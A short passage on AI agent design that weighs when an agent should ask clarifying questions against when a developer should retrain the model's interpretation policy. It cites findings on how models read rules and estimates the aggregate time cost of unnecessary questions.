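The agent and the developer should use different kinds of reach. When the agent decides whether to ask, it should count the 300 and not the 3 million, because the shop's owner knows nothing about other people's accounts and the 3 million are therefore no evidence of what the owner meant. The developer chooses how the model interprets unclear instructions everywhere, and should judge that choice by the reach of the policy. The developer may therefore be justified in retraining the model over a harm too small to justify interrupting one user.

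A model may already have habits of interpretation before developers give it any. When He and colleagues gave their models no interpretive strategy, the models' judgments often came closest to the strategies that read rules expansively, though this varied from rule to rule. This doesn't show that the models would also stretch their permissions, because reading a privacy rule expansively forbids more, while reading "clean up the mailing list" expansively allows more. A developer would have to test separately how a model reads restrictions and how it reads permissions.

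Unnecessary questions add up in the same way. If each of 10 million agents asked one a day, and each question took ten seconds to answer, users would spend almost 28,000 hours a day answering them. Before changing when its agents ask, a developer could try the new setting in a small share of accounts and count both the mistakes it prevents and the questions it adds.
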